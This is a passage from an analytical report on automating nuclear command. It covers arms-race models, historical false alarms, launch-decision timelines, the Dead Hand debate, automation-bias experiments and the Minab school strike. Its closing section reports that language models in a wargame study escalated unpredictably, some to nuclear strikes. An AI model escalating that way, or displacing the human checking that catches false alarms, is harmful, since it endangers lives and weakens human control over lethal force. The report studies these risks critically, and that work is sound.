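When the model is applied to AI in command systems, a government's suspicion can be dangerous even if it doesn't believe its rival has automated anything. It is enough for the government to believe that automation would have little downside for the rival, or that the rival believes the same about the government. The Pentagon's January memorandum, which treats slowness as a greater danger than imperfect alignment, might lower a foreign analyst's estimate of that downside. Small changes in such estimates can have large effects. If the top of the believed range falls from 1.5 to 1.1, the share that arms rises from 17 to 50 per cent, and at 1 everyone arms.

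The loss from being the only slow side, d, matters just as much. If d is 0.3 instead of 1, and costs run from 0 to 0.9, only about 14 per cent of states arm. A state whose submarines would survive a first strike may well face a loss that small. The model also assumes that leaders follow the reasoning to its end, which takes nine steps in the first case. A cabinet that stopped after three would arm only if its cost were below 0.3.

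### What talk can do

The race in this model comes from ignorance on both sides, and Baliga and Sjöström note that it cannot take hold if either government's cost of arming is public knowledge. In the illustration with costs up to 0.9, a government with a publicly known cost of 0.2 or more could safely hold back, because only hardliners would then arm against it.

Governments can't credibly announce what arming would cost them, because every government wants its rival to stay unarmed and would claim to be peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström found that talk can still help, even when lying carries no penalty and nothing said is binding. In their model, each government calls itself a "hawk" or a "dove" before deciding whether to arm. Those with the lowest costs, including the hardliners, say dove because they plan to arm and want an unarmed victim. Those with high costs say dove and mean it. The governments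 in between say hawk, because they care most about matching their rival and this message removes the uncertainty about what it will do. If both say hawk, each has shown that it is not a hardliner and both hold back, but if only one says hawk, both arm.

When both sides send dovish messages, each learns that the other is not one of the in-between governments. Fear spreads from the toughest governments to the mildest through those in between, so ruling them out stops the spread. Baliga and Sjöström prove that when hardliners are rare enough, talk can cut the probability of a race from one to almost zero.

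Hardliners must be very rare for this outcome to be possible. When they make up 11 per cent of governments, as in the illustration, the equations for it have no solution. If µ is cut to about 0.008, so that just under 1 per cent of governments are hardliners, talk keeps both sides unarmed in roughly 61 per cent of pairings, whereas without talk everyone would still arm. Hardliners would have to be far rarer than that for the race to almost disappear.

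Peaceful governments also suffer, because a hardliner sometimes pretends to be peaceful and catches them unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström cite the naval agreement of 1935, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35 per cent of Britain's but did not intend to comply. They read Britain's approach to Germany in 1912 as sincere, but Germany rejected Churchill's proposed "naval holiday" and the battleship race continued.

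They describe two situations in which talk cannot help. One is a faulty warning system, since a sincere promise does not prevent a false alarm. The other is when striking first brings so large an advantage that most governments have the payoffs in the first table. The 2024 statement by China and the United States on human control of nuclear weapons is talk in the model's sense, because no court enforces it. Judging by the model, it could still be quite useful if both governments already think the other would very probably prefer not to automate.

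### The fear of starting a race

In Baliga and Sjöström's model, governments choose only once whether to arm. Real rivals face that choice repeatedly, so a state that arms now may provoke its rival to arm later. Balsgaard repeated the game indefinitely and found that the fear of provoking a rival can outweigh the fear that the rival is arming.

In the outcome Balsgaard describes, each government holds back as long as the other does. If either arms, every government that is willing to arm at all does so from then on. If governments care enough about the future, those that merely fear being left behind never arm first, and even some hardliners hold back. In the illustration with costs up to 1.5, if each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, about 3 per cent of governments arm at the start, compared with 17 per cent in the one-off game. Balsgaard offers this restraint as an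 explanation for why so few countries have acquired nuclear weapons.

He also found that governments that would never arm make the repeated game more dangerous, because they encourage hardliners, who can arm against them without ever facing a response. In a single round, these governments calm everyone because they are no threat.

This is a serious objection to the idea that suspicion leads to a race, but it is weaker for software than for warheads. The restraint depends on each side noticing when the other arms. Automation is hard to observe from outside, so a government that expects to hide it has less reason to fear a response. A government could also mistake an innocent upgrade for the first move and begin the punishment. Even for visible weapons, Balsgaard's result shows only that restraint can last if both sides expect it to.

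### A laboratory arms race

In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) studied whether people reason this way through an experiment with 228 students at an Australian university. The students played in pairs for thirteen rounds and earned money from small lotteries. In each of the first twelve rounds, they could spend one Australian dollar on a "token" representing a rocket. For a dollar and a half, a player with more tokens could "deactivate" the other, who then lost all earlier lottery winnings and 90 per cent of later ones. If the two had equal numbers, a strike ruined both.

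A strike brought no profit, so two players who each cared only about money, and knew the same was true of the other, would never have struck or bought a token. The students bought an average of more than seven tokens each, and in 13 of 29 pairs (45 per cent), one student struck. A one-token lead was often enough to prompt a strike. One student gained a lead in 17 pairs, and in nine of these the leader struck immediately.

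When the students could not see each other's tokens, strikes fell to 3 of 29 pairs (10 per cent). Students still spent 7.60 dollars each on tokens, compared with 7.22 dollars when tokens were visible. This comparison is a little unfair because many of the races with visible tokens ended early in a strike, which left less time to spend. Among pairs that stayed at peace, students spent more when they could see each other's tokens (10.38 dollars against 7.96).

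In another version, one player started half a token ahead and the two could never be equal. The share of pairs in which a player struck rose to 70 per cent. It fell to 27 per cent when Abbink and colleagues kept the head start but let the players bargain each round over how to split seven dollars. Players who agreed received their shares instead of that round's lottery winnings, and a strike ended the bargaining for good.

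Students risking lottery winnings face much lower stakes than leaders who could lose cities. But the experiment does show that people will arm heavily against a threat that has no rational basis, even when they cannot see whether it exists. The low rate of strikes when tokens were hidden is more encouraging. A player who couldn't see the other's strength couldn't be sure of winning. If that also applies to states, secret automation might feed an arms race while discouraging anyone from starting a war over it. But a surprise attack on a nuclear power depends on far more than who has the better software.

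### Races begun on mistaken beliefs

The United States started the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, largely because it feared that Germany would build one. The fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered the splitting of uranium in December 1938, and the next August Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. But by 1942 the German army had concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and the German work continued on a small scale. In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg that made this fairly clear. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered.

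The "missile gap" began with better evidence of a real Soviet programme. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and sped up the American missile programmes when he took office. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped to bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and even that was probably too high. The United States still went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known what the Soviet Union was planning. By then the Soviet Union was building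 missiles in large numbers.

In both cases a false belief helped to start a very large programme, which is consistent with the models. But in the models a government that learns its rival is holding back would hold back too, whereas these programmes continued after the false beliefs were corrected. A suspicion can apparently create interests that keep a programme going after the suspicion is disproved. By 1944 the war with Japan was unfinished and a huge industrial effort was close to success. In 1961 the air force, Congress and the manufacturers all had reasons to want missiles.

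The German case also wasn't a full spiral, because Germany knew little about the American work and so did not speed up in response. The missile gap comes closer, but the Soviet Union had other reasons to build, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Both cases are also famous because the mistake was so expensive. Suspicions that officials examined and dropped are much harder to find in the historical record, so a list of well-known races will make suspicion look more powerful than it is. Satellites can't photograph software, so a false belief about it could last much longer than the missile gap did.

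### Backing down instead of matching

In the models, a government can only arm or hold back. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) provides rare evidence of another response, from experiments on how people react to a nuclear threat carried out by a machine.

Schwartz and Horowitz had participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he keeps the final decision. In the other he announces that an AI system will launch automatically, and British and American intelligence confirm that it is switched on. The participants were 800 British citizens in 2023, about 1,060 more in 2024, who read milder wording, and 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. Each citizen read one version, while the MPs read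 both in random order.

The first group of citizens put the chance that Russia would carry out its threat 12 percentage points higher when the threat was automated, and the chance of an accidental launch 13 points higher. The share who strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line was 20 per cent with automation, compared with 11 per cent without it. The second group also found the automated threat more believable, but its greater reluctance to cross the line was not statistically significant.

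The MPs responded differently. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both versions and did not think automation made accidents more likely. Yet their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when a machine would carry out the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate, since nobody can reason with a computer in a crisis, or may have thought retreat would be easier to explain to voters. This is suggestive evidence at best, because there were only 117 MPs and one of the two main measures did not change.

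An MP who would back down by keeping British aircraft out of Estonia would not necessarily want Britain to build its own automated launch system, and the experiment did not include a question about that. The closest measure was citizens' support for more military spending, which automation did not significantly change. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected an increase, but they point out that any explicit nuclear threat already alarmed people so much that automation could add little. They also think that a target would take longer to build up its forces than to give way in a crisis, so a survey about one crisis would miss the buildup. The scenario also leaves no doubt about the machine, because two intelligence services vouch for it, whereas a real government would probably have to act on much weaker evidence.

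The results do suggest a reason to automate that is unrelated to fear of a rival's software. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), a later commentary on the experiment, warns that an aggressive state may be tempted to automate because it makes threats more effective. In Baliga and Sjöström's terms, such a state gains more from arming when its rival does not, which could turn a cautious government into a hardliner. Once other governments thought this likely, they would have to allow for it, whether or not anyone had built the system.

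Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who have argued since 2019 that the United States should build its own version of the Soviet Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the argument is that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave leaders too little time to respond. That argument would apply even if no rival had automated anything.

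## When does human review put a state at a disadvantage?

Judging the case for an American Dead Hand requires knowing how much a pause for human review would disadvantage a state. That depends on how soon the weapons would arrive and how much the state would lose if they landed before it responded.

### Half an hour from launch to impact

A land-based missile from Russia takes about thirty minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) divides that time into steps. Blair had been a missile launch officer before he became a scholar, but the schedule is his own reconstruction, not an official document.

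| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command explains the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while ground radars detect the missiles (minutes 10–15) |
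| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room writes and sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, then aim and unlock their missiles |
| 22–27 | The silo missiles launch |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The president gets about a minute of briefing and seven minutes to decide. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives less than a minute for the briefing and fewer than ten for the decision. If the radars don't confirm the attack until minute 15, the president would have only two minutes to think about confirmed information. Blair adds that senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and that those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

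Carrying out the order takes the last third of the half-hour, and this part seems to have changed little in decades. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president's decision. On Blair's schedule, the first missiles leave their silos after five minutes.

The whole schedule describes a president who wants to fire the silo missiles before an attack destroys them. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) consider this the least likely situation in which a president might want to use nuclear weapons quickly. They think the most likely is a regional war in which an enemy has already used a nuclear weapon. The pressure to respond would then build over hours or days, and ten more minutes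 of checking would hardly matter. They also point out that officers can go back and forth between the evidence and the options.

### Shorter flights

A missile from a submarine near the American coast can arrive in about fifteen minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. If it reached the silos in that time, the president would have to decide by minute 10 for even the first American missile to launch before impact. On Blair's schedule, the briefing is only just ending then.

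Some newer weapons could strike even sooner. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) quotes a RAND engineer who says that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Six minutes into Blair's schedule, officers are still trying to reach the president, so shortening his deliberation would not let a state respond in time. But a missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes, so it would have to be launched from within that distance of its target.

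Distance also matters for glide vehicles, the other main type of hypersonic weapon, which ride up on a large rocket and then manoeuvre through the atmosphere towards their targets. O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, points out that on a long flight a glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile. Officers would know less about where it was going but would have more time to react. He adds that submarines could already threaten Washington with cruise missiles during the Cold War.

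An undetected attack may be the more serious problem, because deciding faster would not help a state that doesn't know it is under attack. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the coast to escape detection for their entire flight. Chambers and colleagues judged in 2019 that American warning sensors were poorly placed to track cruise missiles or gliders, and that a remedy was many years away.

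### What a minute of checking is worth

Schelling notes in *The strategy of conflict* (1960; 1980 edition) that a warning system may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, so that nobody responds, or a seagull for a plane, so that someone starts a war. More money can reduce both errors, but with a fixed budget, stricter criteria against one usually make the other more likely.

The same trade-off applies to the time that people spend checking an alarm. A simple formula can illustrate it, although all the numbers below are invented. If a state checks for t minutes before it acts, its expected cost is

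cost = (1 − p)·H·e^(−kt) + p·L·t

The chance that the alarm is real is p, and H is the harm of launching on a false one. The speed at which checking exposes errors is k. With k at 0.5, each minute of checking exposes about 39 per cent of the false alarms that have survived so far. L is what the state loses for each minute it waits if the attack is real. The first half of the formula is therefore the expected harm from a mistaken launch, which shrinks as checking goes on, and the second half is the expected harm from delay, which grows. The total is lowest when one more minute would add as much harm as it removes:

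t = (1/k)·ln[(1 − p)kH/(pL)]

The table uses k = 0.5 and H = 1,000 throughout.

| Situation | p | L | Best checking time | Chance that a false alarm survives the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.01 | 10 | 17.0 minutes | 1 in 4,950 |
| Crisis | 0.1 | 10 | 12.2 minutes | 1 in 450 |
| Crisis, vulnerable forces | 0.1 | 100 | 7.6 minutes | 1 in 45 |
| Crisis, survivable forces | 0.1 | 1 | 16.8 minutes | 1 in 4,500 |

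Between the first row and the third, the state gives up a little over half its checking time, but a false alarm becomes 110 times more likely to get past the check. The number of undetected errors falls exponentially with checking time, so the lost minutes would have removed most of the errors that were left. The last row shows that a state can regain nearly all its checking time, even in a crisis, if its forces can survive an attack.

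A rival's automation could affect p before any alarm sounds. A government that believes a machine on the other side might launch by mistake has some reason to take every warning more seriously. In the table, a tenfold rise in p cuts the state's checking time by almost five minutes, even if nothing has happened to its own forces.

A state with silo missiles loses almost nothing by waiting until the incoming warheads are about to land, and then may lose all its missiles, whereas the formula assumes the same loss each minute. The formula also leaves out errors that no amount of checking would catch, such as those from a faulty program that feeds every screen. And 1,000 may be far too low for H if a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. Each tenfold increase in H adds 4.6 minutes to the best checking time.

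### What checking has caught

On 9 November 1979, alarms sounded at NORAD and several other military sites (UPI, 2019). The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. A test scenario simulating a Soviet attack had got into the live warning system. Duty officers compared the screens with data directly from the satellites and radars, which had detected no launches. NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack.

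A faulty computer chip caused the false alarm on 3 June 1980. Screens at American command posts showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200, according to The Black Vault, a website that publishes declassified documents. The changing numbers were a reason to doubt the warning. Officers convened a threat assessment conference, a call in which commanders compare what they know, and NORAD's own sensors again showed no attack. The check lasted long enough for bomber crews to start boarding their aircraft.

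Three days later the computers produced almost the same false information. The White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says officers contained the alarm without a threat assessment conference. Some bomber crews still started their engines. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter he considered the situation "very serious".

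On 26 September 1983, sunlight on cloud tops caused Soviet satellites to report missile launches. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov saw a warning of five launches, marked as highly reliable. He knew the military had rushed the system into service only months earlier, and he couldn't see why the United States would start a war with five missiles. His technicians also found nothing on radar or through their telescopes. He told his duty officer the alarm was false, by most accounts within about five minutes.

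The empty radar screens were probably weak evidence so early in the alert, since Soviet radars could confirm an attack only about halfway through the missiles' flight. Petrov relied mainly on his judgement of the machine and of American intentions. The American officers in 1979 had better evidence because they could check the sensors that fed their screens.

Chambers and colleagues report that people identified every past false warning as false before it led to a presidential decision on nuclear weapons. They consider a massive American launch in response to a false warning extremely unlikely, partly because there are now more safeguards. Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that false warnings are much harder to produce than they used to be.

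This is good evidence that review works, but none of these alarms occurred during a war between nuclear powers, when officers would be more likely to believe a warning and some of their sensors might already be damaged. There was also less time to spare than the good outcomes suggest. If American commanders in 1979 had believed that they had only six minutes, they would have had to act while NORAD was still checking.

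### The case for an American Dead Hand

Lowther and McGiffin worry about a real attack that succeeds because the response comes too late. An enemy will hold back only if it expects retaliation, and it may stop expecting retaliation if it thinks it can destroy the command system or kill the leaders before anyone gives an order. A slow decision process could then help bring on the attack that nuclear forces exist to prevent.

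They consider three other remedies. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike, but they object that it would have to accept many American deaths, perhaps including its leaders', before it responded. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent, which they call contrary to American values. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals to put them under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control, but the plan could fail if one country refused to take part. Their fourth option is an AI system that detects an attack, selects a response the president approved earlier and directs the forces to carry it out. They admit that AI has often failed, and they don't insist on this option.

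The two writers gave a fuller design about five years later in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would carry that choice out. A president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the enemy. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on an assessment before it was passed on, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

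The strongest part of this proposal is the peacetime meeting. Presidents don't take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president under attack would be deciding for the first time, within minutes, and possibly while running to a bunker. The same person would probably choose better after several days of discussion. On this view, automation moves human review to before an attack, when people have time to do it properly.

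A president can decide in advance how to respond to an attack, but people can check whether one is happening only when the alarm comes. In 1979, the alarm came from a test scenario, so even the most carefully chosen response would have been to an attack that wasn't happening. Using several algorithms would have helped if some of them had received data directly from the satellites, but not if they had all received the same false data.

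O'Brien raises a related objection to Lowther and McGiffin's comparison with the board game Go, at which computers beat the best human players. Both Go players can see every piece, but in a war an enemy would feed false information to American sensors and destroy some of them. O'Brien doubts that software would cope with this better than people. The automatic mode also has to detect incoming weapons before it can respond, so it would fail against the stealthy cruise missiles that were part of the reason for proposing it. Perimeter does not need to detect missiles in flight, because it reacts to explosions and lost communications.

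### Forces that can wait

The main reply to Lowther and McGiffin is that most American nuclear weapons don't need a quick decision. Chambers and colleagues note that submarines on patrol can take evasive action and that bombers can move to other airfields if the warning comes early enough. Silo missiles can't move, but each carries a single warhead, so an attack on them would gain the enemy relatively little. On Blair's schedule, American submarines begin to fire 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

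Retaliating sooner would not save the people targeted by incoming warheads, because retaliation cannot stop missiles already in flight. Retaliating sooner might destroy some weapons that the enemy had kept in reserve.

While both superpowers were still building their first long-range missiles, Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that accidents can lead to war only through the decisions they trigger. A false alarm is dangerous mainly because leaders believe that whoever strikes first gains an enormous advantage. If a state would lose nothing by waiting an hour to strike, it can use that hour to check whether war has really begun.

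Schelling thought that better warning and survivable forces compete for money and lead to different behaviour when an alarm comes. Leaders who depend on warning must choose between starting a war by mistake and losing their weapons. They don't face that choice if their forces can survive an attack. Survivable forces also give the enemy less reason to fear a hasty American launch, and so less reason to rush its own.

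The number of accidents is a poor measure of the risk of accidental war. Critics in 1960 thought that keeping armed bombers in the air made accidents more likely. Schelling was willing to suppose they were right, but argued that the practice could still make accidental war less likely, because a country with part of its force safely in the air had less reason to react immediately to an ambiguous warning.

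Chambers and colleagues accept much of this but still want to keep the option of a quick launch. Russia cannot be confident in a strike on the silos if the missiles might be gone when its warheads arrive, and this uncertainty may help deter it. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the missiles ready, but it doesn't require a promise to fire them quickly, let alone a machine that does so, because an attacker only has to believe that a launch is possible.

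### If the leaders are the target

Submarines and other forces that can survive for weeks remove the pressure to launch quickly only if someone with the authority to use them also survives and can send them an order. Of all the threats to decision time, Chambers and colleagues worry most about a cruise missile or glider aimed at the national leadership. A president who expected to die, or to lose contact with the forces, might order a launch early even though the submarines were safe.

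A state has other protections besides speed. American law sets out a line of succession, and the government has fixed, mobile and flying command posts. Chambers and colleagues recommend sturdier communications and think a few extra minutes of warning would be most useful for getting the president out of danger. O'Brien suggests restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, which would give a president hours in the air to assess the situation.

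He also mentions Britain's letters of last resort, sealed instructions that each prime minister writes for submarine commanders to open if the government has been destroyed. The commander can take a long time to confirm that it has. For such letters to work on American submarines, the codes that unlock the weapons would have to be kept on board, because according to Blair they are included in the launch orders. Any such arrangement gives more people the means to start a nuclear war, so making communications reliable would be better if that is possible.

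The danger to leaders is therefore the best reason to worry about delay, but it mostly supports spending on communications and succession. An automatic launch system would also address that danger, but it would remove the person who might notice a false alarm.

### What AI changes

Vaddi suggested on ChinaTalk that AI might give a president more minutes to choose between attacking, waiting and doing something else, by detecting an attack faster and combining intelligence more quickly. Detection can't get much faster, though, because satellites already detect a launch within about a minute. Chambers and colleagues write that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes in a large missile attack, and that reducing false alarms may be a better use of money.

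There is more time to save between minutes 1 and 10, when officers assess the threat, find the president and explain the situation. Software could speed up the assessment and prepare a clearer briefing, but it can't do much when an adviser doesn't answer the phone. Chambers and colleagues also found that most senior officials have had very little practice with nuclear decisions, so regular exercises might save as much time as new software.

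In the formula, better analysis raises k. If k doubles to 1 in the crisis with vulnerable forces, the best checking time falls from 7.6 to 4.5 minutes, and the chance that a false alarm goes undetected falls from 1 in 45 to 1 in 90. But if the loss from holding back its forces also doubles, raising L to 200, the state has only 3.8 minutes to check and the chance returns to 1 in 45. This assumes that the software exposes errors faster. Whether reviewers can properly check an AI's output is a separate problem.

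A rival's AI is most likely to raise L if it helps the rival find weapons. The Arms Control Association expects swarms of reconnaissance drones, combined with software that processes radar and satellite data, to threaten mobile missile launchers sooner than submarines. A country that relies on those launchers might respond by putting more warheads on missiles it can fire on warning. This would matter most to states with few or no submarines.

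A rival's decision to automate its launches has a much weaker effect on whether human review is a disadvantage. A missile takes thirty minutes to cross the Arctic whether a general or a program ordered the launch, and the defender's response time starts only when the missile leaves the ground. Software might help an attacker prepare in secret or coordinate a more complicated strike, but a state whose forces can survive that strike loses little by checking for ten minutes. For nuclear launch, the claim that review becomes a disadvantage simply because a rival has abandoned it therefore looks weak.

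### Where seconds do decide

Human review can put a state at a disadvantage in missile defence because the defender has to hit the weapon before it lands. A missile that skims the sea at just under the speed of sound may appear over a ship's horizon about 90 seconds before impact. Navies therefore use guns such as the American Phalanx, which can detect, track and fire at a target automatically. Firing late may lose the ship, which is far worse than the ammunition a false alarm usually wastes. With H at 1 instead of 1,000, p at 0.1 and L at 100, the formula gives a best checking time of zero.

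During the Iraq war in 2003, however, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for missiles and shot both down, killing three airmen. Air defence crews may therefore have good reason to spend a few seconds checking a target when friendly aircraft are nearby, even if they cannot spend minutes.

Cyber defence can also require decisions faster than people can make them. The Slammer worm of January 2003 doubled the number of infected computers about every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. A program that cuts suspicious machines off from the network will sometimes isolate a healthy one, but an administrator can reconnect it. A program that retaliated against another country's command network would be far more dangerous, because its mistakes could start a war and nobody could undo them.

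The fast systems and the slow ones increasingly share equipment. Chambers and colleagues describe work to bring missile-defence sensors into nuclear command, control and communications, which should give the warning teams more data to check an alarm against. But engineers who build software to guide interceptors have good reason to accept many false alarms so that they miss very few missiles. If the nuclear warning system used that software's detections without a stricter threshold, it would inherit a false-alarm rate suited to a weapon whose mistakes usually do very little harm.

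## Does human review still work when an AI supplies the picture?

An officer who receives a false detection from another program may have ten minutes to check it but no other information to compare it with. People catch errors by comparing a warning with something else, such as raw sensor data, a colleague's opinion or their own knowledge of how the equipment fails. A decision-support system can remove many of these checks without reducing anyone's authority. It can also set the pace by showing the next item as soon as the officer has dealt with the last.

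### Review without a second source

More time does little for a reviewer in this position. In the earlier formula for checking time, a state in a crisis with vulnerable forces did best to check for 7.6 minutes, after which 1 false alarm in 45 remained undetected. Suppose that a tenth of false alarms leave no trace in anything the reviewer can see, because one faulty program feeds every screen. The chance that a false alarm survives t minutes of checking is then

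0.1 + 0.9·e^(−0.5t)

After 7.6 minutes, about 1 false alarm in 8 gets through. Doubling the time lowers this only to 1 in 10, and adding more would not lower it further.

Stanislav Petrov could doubt the Soviet false alarm of 1983 partly because he knew the warning system's weaknesses. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz contrast him with an official who has a model that estimates a 94 per cent probability of a launch, but whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. That official would have no particular reason to doubt the number, but could still ask, as Petrov did, whether such an attack made sense.

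A recent case from conventional war shows how review can fail in this way. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a US strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. At least 168 people died, according to the UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that merges satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and ranks targets with the help of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have worked on them at once.

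The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval base. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Target vetting, a check on the underlying intelligence, was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone did it. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to spot stale intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it.

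Former officials have blamed people rather than AI for the strike. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that commanders kept the final decision and that nothing published so far shows that software chose the school by itself. A paper file with the same error could have led to the same strike. But if the staff did assume that Maven had checked the data, the software weakened human review even though it made no decision. The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so this account depends on what officials have told reporters.

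### How often people follow bad advice

Experiments can measure automation bias more directly. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify an aircraft as their own side's or an enemy's from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

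People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the best informed. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. If the same pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course could make some of them more likely to accept bad advice from an AI.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The accuracy results cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

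| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets also responded to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues think military training and education about AI may explain this, but did not test it. The cadets were also much better at the task. The public's practice score was barely above chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. The estimates in the third row adjust for practice scores, and the difference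 between the groups remains. However, the two surveys were three years apart, and the cadets volunteered.

The last row probably overstates people's distrust of the AI. The percentages seem to include all the easy rounds with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the participant. If so, someone who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

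The 8 per cent error rate among trained people may not carry over to a president, because the participants could look at the aircraft themselves, while a president reading a summary of radar data has no such independent source. About half the advice in the experiment was also wrong, whereas a good warning system would be right nearly all the time, which could make its rare errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

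### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The crews who shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq war were under time pressure and had poor information. They operated Patriot, an American air-defence system whose software tracks and classifies approaching objects. Depending on its settings, the system recommends a shot or fires by itself.

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the software of a US Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because of a fault on the Tornado. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace that other units had. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both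 airmen.

The British inquiry found that the crew's training had focused on generic threats and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. It also concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting might therefore have saved the aircraft, but the crew believed a missile was about to hit them.

On 2 April another Patriot unit saw what looked like a ballistic missile. By most accounts, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready as a precaution but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The crew seem to have thought that the decision to fire was still theirs, but in automatic mode they could only stop the system from firing.

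Horowitz and Kahn describe the shootings as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The normal practice of favouring automatic settings made the error more dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions over a few weeks, while Iraq fired few missiles, so even a low rate of misidentification was likely to endanger some friendly aircraft. A crew looking at a single track could easily overlook this.

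### What language models recommend in a crisis

If a language model drafts the options, its tendencies could affect what leaders consider. In each run of an early test by Rivera and colleagues (2024), one model controlled all eight invented countries as they interacted for two simulated weeks. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The models dated from 2023, and the most violent was a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained from a text predictor into an assistant.

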